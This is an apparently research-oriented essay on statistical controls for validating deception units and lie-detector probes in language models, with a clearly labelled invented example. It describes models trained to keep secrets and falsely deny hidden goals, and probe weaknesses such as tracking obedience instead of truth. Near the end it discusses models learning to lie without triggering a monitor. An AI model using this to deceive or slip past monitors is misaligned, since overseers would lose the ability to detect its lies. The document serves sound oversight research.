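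Testing against randomness is an older idea. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues showed that saliency maps can still look plausible after someone randomizes the network's weights. A year later Hewitt and Liang proposed testing probes with control tasks, in which every word gets an arbitrary label. If the probe can learn those labels too, its success with real labels is weak evidence about the network.

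Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained them on language models with up to 6.9 billion weights and on randomized copies. A language model described each feature, and the researchers scored the description by how well it predicted where the feature was active. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. But features from random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens, while those from the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range.

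*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the trained language model but held parts of the autoencoder at or near random values. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for their descriptions, compared with 0.90 for normal autoencoders. For editing facts in the model, they scored 0.73 and normal ones scored 0.72. In the most successful restricted version, training could still turn each feature's direction by up to 37 degrees from its random start, which leaves room to learn. With the directions fixed, the editing score fell to about 0.6, which is still high for untrained directions.

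A good method can pass such a test. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for concepts in the individual dimensions of language models. It reports that the same search on untrained copies found none of 175 concepts in two models and 11 in a third.

A random comparison can also be too easy to beat. *PhysSAE* (2026) studies networks that solve physics equations, where most quantities vary smoothly across space. Shuffling a quantity's values destroys that smoothness, so every concept easily beat its shuffled version. The study instead used untrained networks and networks trained on other equations as controls. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) applies increasingly strict controls to models of gene activity and, in its final audit, requires a result to beat the toughest of them.

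For the deception unit, shuffling labels across the whole data set is the easier control to pass. If lies are more common on some topics, a unit could pass it by recognising topics. Shuffling labels only among answers on the same topic keeps the link between topic and lying, so the unit has to do better than a topic detector.

### Turning random runs into a p-value

Suppose a developer retrains the network B times with shuffled labels, and b of those runs score at least as well as the real one. The permutation p-value is

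p = (1 + b) / (1 + B)

The 1s stand for the real run. If the labels made no difference, the real run would be one of B + 1 similar runs and would have a 1/(B + 1) chance of coming first. Thirty randomizations therefore cannot give a p-value below 1/31, or 0.032, however far ahead the real network is. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 randomizations, and reaching 0.01 takes at least 99.

Leaving out the 1s gives b/B, which can be zero. According to *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016), much public software does this, and most published p-values from such tests are too low by about 1/B. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula with the 1s is exact under certain conditions, including that the random arrangements all differ from one another and from the real one.

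Only separate randomizations count towards B, because runs that share a map also share its chance features. Caranzano and colleagues trained 600 networks per model on their 30 extra random maps, but the p-value from testing the real map against those maps still could not go below 0.032.

Searching through many units requires a correction for multiple comparisons, which the salmon study lacked. If none of Steerling-8B's 33,732 named units had anything to do with lying, about 1,700 would still pass a test at 0.05. Dividing the cutoff by the number of units would solve this, but reaching such a low p-value would take more than 670,000 random runs. A method that needs fewer runs is to record the best score any unit achieves in each random run, then compare the best unit's real score with those scores. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) did this in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*,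 using 200 random regroupings of their texts.

A developer who names a unit before training and tests only that unit has run one test and needs no correction for multiple comparisons, which is an advantage over sparse autoencoder features. The advantage disappears if the "deception" unit fails and the developer then tries "trickery" and "evasion".

A detector chosen from many candidates also needs a test on new data. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes. Picking a single best probe raised the AUC by 0.032. Picking the best one for each type of deception raised it by 0.108, but that choice came after seeing the results, so some of the larger gain may be luck.

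### Showing that a difference is small

The p-value helps show that a unit does better than random ones. To establish exclusivity, the developer has to show that something is absent, and failing to find it is not enough. As in the comparison of P-NET's real and random maps, the whole confidence interval for the difference has to lie within a margin set in advance. The usual equivalence test uses a 90% interval, which is equivalent to testing at the 5% level that the difference is below the margin and, separately, that it is above minus the margin.

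Lines spoken in role-play and ordinary honest answers both have the true label "honest", so if the unit's value separates them, it carries information beyond its label. If the developer accepts an AUC between 0.45 and 0.55, the whole 90% interval must fall within that range. With n answers of each kind and no real difference, the standard error is about 0.41/√n. With 100 of each, the interval extends 0.067 either way, so even a perfect unit cannot pass. With 1,000 of each, it extends 0.021. Too small a sample therefore prevents a pass, which is safer than an ordinary significance test, where a small sample makes it easier to report "no significant difference".

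### The list

Each control below compares the unit with a null hypothesis, the assumption that the data must rule out before the unit passes.

| Control | Null hypothesis | Statistic | What a pass supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking, on new kinds of data | A simple text classifier detects lies at least as well | Difference in AUC | The unit follows lying in the situations tested | Other situations |
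| Exclusivity | With the true label fixed, the unit reveals another property by more than the margin | AUC for that property | No large leak about that property | Properties nobody tested |
| Use: setting the unit | An equally large random change has as much effect | Change in the share of false answers | Later layers treat the unit as its name suggests | Whether ordinary lies depend on it |
| Use: replacing unnamed values | Too few lies survive when the unnamed units take values from an honest answer | Share of lies that survive | The named units are enough to produce the lies | Lies of other kinds |
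| Stability | Too many retrained copies fail the tracking test | Number of failures | The result does not depend on lucky starting weights | Mistakes that all copies share |
| Shuffled labels or random wiring | Units with random labels or wiring do as well | Permutation p-value | The labels or wiring contributed something | Errors in the labels or the database |
| Planted truth | The unit cannot tell a lie from the same words said sincerely | AUC | The unit detects more than the text shows | Whether natural lies look like planted ones |

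The right control depends on how the unit got its name. A pathway unit needs the random-map control, which randomizes the wiring, and a concept unit needs the shuffled-concept control, which randomizes the labels.

### What these tests have found for lie detectors

Results on new data often depend on how the researchers group the lies. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports overall AUCs of 0.94 and 0.98 for its detector on two Llama models. On lies that nobody had instructed the model to tell, the AUCs fall to between 0.53 and 0.72. The overall AUCs therefore don't show that the detector fails on the kind of lie a monitor mainly exists to catch.

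Testing a probe on new topics alone is a weak check of whether it detects lying. The probe in *Rift* (2026) was trained on lies about geography and then perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But the lies may have shared a template, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned to detect the template rather than lying.

A monitor also needs a threshold, which AUC does not evaluate. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) re-examined a well-known probe that reportedly caught at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of honest answers. After they corrected a mistake in how its code set the threshold, the probe caught 73.2% of lies.

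Exclusivity has proved harder to show. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes on cases where truth and obedience conflict. In one case, they asked a model for 7 + 6 in square brackets and supplied two answers: "(13)", which is correct but disobeys the instruction, and "[11]", which is wrong but obeys it. Almost every probe rated the wrong, obedient answers as more truthful. One probe, trained on nearly 130,000 answers, scored 0.906 on lies told in character but only 0.032 here, so it was tracking obedience much more closely than truth. The one probe that did well on this test had ranked false answers above true ones on other tests.

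A new probe, trained with added examples in which the instructions demand a false answer, scored 1.000 on the obedience test and on two similar ones. Better labels can therefore fix a known confusion, but an unknown one may remain. On another model, an older probe passed all three tests almost perfectly but scored 0.171 when true and false answers both appeared under instructions to play a character such as a flat-earther.

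Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found that two deception probes often wrongly flagged sarcasm, "wrong answers only" games, and actors or translators repeating a deceptive line. Each of these cases would make a good exclusivity test for the deception unit.

Interventions can show that a unit's name describes when the unit is active but doesn't describe what it does. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied a sparse autoencoder feature that is most active when a model says it is only an AI. Without intervention, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained such a disclaimer. Turning the feature up far enough removed all the disclaimers, and at a middle setting the model sometimes spoke like a contemplative philosopher instead.

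Suppressing three features together produced placeholder text in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 for equally large changes in random directions. The random changes also did some damage, reducing the variety of the model's vocabulary by a third. The intervention control therefore compares changing the unit with making a random change, rather than with making no change.

A unit that fails the intervention test can still be good at detecting deception. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) found that success at detecting deception and success at controlling it do not always go together, and Gupta and colleagues agree that failed steering does not refute detection. But evidence that the model uses the unit matters if the developer wants to prevent lies by suppressing the unit's activation, or to argue that the model cannot lie without increasing it.

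Tests in which researchers plant the truth in a model have produced both the worst and the best results. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to keep secrets. One kind treats the user as a woman, using feminine forms when translating into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. Three detectors that read activations or answer probabilities had a median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest answers) of 0.81 to 0.85 when models lied on instruction. On the models with secrets, this fell to 0.50 to 0.65, where 0.50 is chance.

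Hollinsworth and colleagues did much better with 163,016 training conversations and a probe that combines many layers and tokens. They compared two models that both deny having the same hidden goal, one falsely and one truthfully. The probe separated their denials with an AUC of 0.995, catching 94% of the lies and flagging 3% of the honest denials. A probe could do this by detecting which model produced the denial, but that would not help it distinguish a model's true hidden goal from other goals, which their probes did with an AUC of up to 0.997. A further check would be to make the model admit its goal, because a probe that only detected the goal would still flag the admission.

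### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A company has a language model with 2,000 named units, one of them called "deception". The company sets its conditions, then tests the unit on 500 lies the model told on instruction, 500 it told unprompted, and 1,000 honest answers.

| Control | Condition | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking, all lies | Beats a text classifier | AUC 0.90 against 0.84; difference 0.04 to 0.08 | Pass |
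| Tracking, unprompted lies | Beats a text classifier | AUC 0.83 against 0.82; difference −0.02 to 0.04 | Fail |
| Exclusivity, role-play | AUC within 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.52; interval 0.50 to 0.54 | Pass |
| Setting the unit | p at most 0.05 | False answers rise from 5% to 25%; at most 9% with any of 99 random changes; p = 0.01 | Pass |
| Replacing unnamed values | At least 90% of lies survive | 35% survive | Fail |
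| Stability | All five copies reach an AUC of 0.85 | Four do; the fifth reaches 0.72 | Fail |
| Shuffled labels | p at most 0.05 | None of 30 runs reaches 0.90; p = 0.032 | Pass |
| Planted truth | AUC above 0.5 | 0.81; interval 0.77 to 0.85 | Pass |

The unit is related to lying, and it learned something from its labels. But for unprompted lies, the text classifier would serve the company just as well. Most lies also depend on the unnamed units, so low activation of the named unit is poor evidence of honesty. Because one copy in five failed, the company cannot assume these results hold for its next model without testing again. Even five successes out of five would have been compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%.

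Suppose one answer in 1,000 is a lie, and the company sets a threshold that flags 1% of honest answers and 40% of lies. Among 100,000 answers, the threshold would miss 60 lies and send reviewers the other 40 along with 999 false alarms, so about one alarm in 26 would be real.

The company then searches all 2,000 units for one that distinguishes 40 false denials of hidden goals from 40 honest ones. A unit named "hesitation" reaches an AUC of 0.73. In 9 of the 30 shuffled runs, at least one unit does as well or better, so the p-value corrected for the search is (1 + 9)/31 = 0.32, which is not significant. The uncorrected p-value is 0.032, because "hesitation" itself never reaches 0.73 in the shuffled runs, but that figure doesn't account for the search.

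### Objections and cheaper substitutes

The obvious objection is the computing time. Training thirty shuffled versions of Steerling would occupy the machines that trained it for nearly two years. Even some of the much smaller pathway networks needed days for a single run, and Caranzano and colleagues limited their 30-map check to five of the faster models.

Several tests that need less compute can provide part of the evidence. Random-direction interventions need no retraining, so running 99 of them is feasible. A developer can also freeze the main body of the model and retrain only the layer that contains the named units. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one processor to train each autoencoder, so training 30 would take about 15 days. Retraining one layer tests what the labels added to the unit, but not how they shaped the rest of the model.

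Small models are another substitute, but a risky one. Heap and colleagues found that description scores separated trained from random networks better in small models than in large ones. A small model may therefore pass a control by a much wider margin than the model people will use.

A tie in accuracy between a real and a random pathway map does not show that the real map's units are meaningless, so the control should compare the quantity that the claim is about. For a deception unit, that is the AUC on lies, not the quality of the model's answers. For a DNA repair unit, it would be the correlation between its activation and measured DNA repair, compared with the same correlation for units that receive random genes.

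A third objection is that a strict list of controls will reject units that would have helped. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope for lie detectors from a strong one. The weak hope is that a detector can be one of many auditing tools, in which case a moderate signal is useful even if it picks up general misbehaviour instead of lying. The strong hope is for confident claims about a model's beliefs, such as at least a 95% chance that the model does not believe it has a certain goal. They judge the weak hope plausible and the strong one far from achievable with the detectors they tested. Later results from Hollinsworth and colleagues make the strong hope seem less remote, at least for planted goals.

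Gupta and colleagues consider the related argument that waiting for strong evidence can be reckless when the possible harm is catastrophic. They reply that weak evidence can justify precautions such as monitoring, as long as nobody describes the evidence as settled.

The controls should therefore depend on what the developer wants to conclude. If an alarm only sends an answer to a reviewer, the unit needs to track lying better than a simpler detector does, with few enough false alarms for the reviewers to handle. The invented unit could do that for instructed lies. If the developer treats the absence of an alarm as evidence that the model is honest, one way of lying that bypasses the unit would defeat the claim, so the claim needs every control on the list.

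Even together, these controls are enough only if nothing has pushed the model to evade the unit. Cooney and colleagues did not train their models against the detectors, and they suggest that strong claims may require one team to train models to lie undetected while another tries to catch them. A developer who penalises the model whenever the "deception" unit is active creates the same pressure by accident, because the model can lower the penalty either by lying less or by lying without activating the unit. The developer would have to run the controls again after such training.
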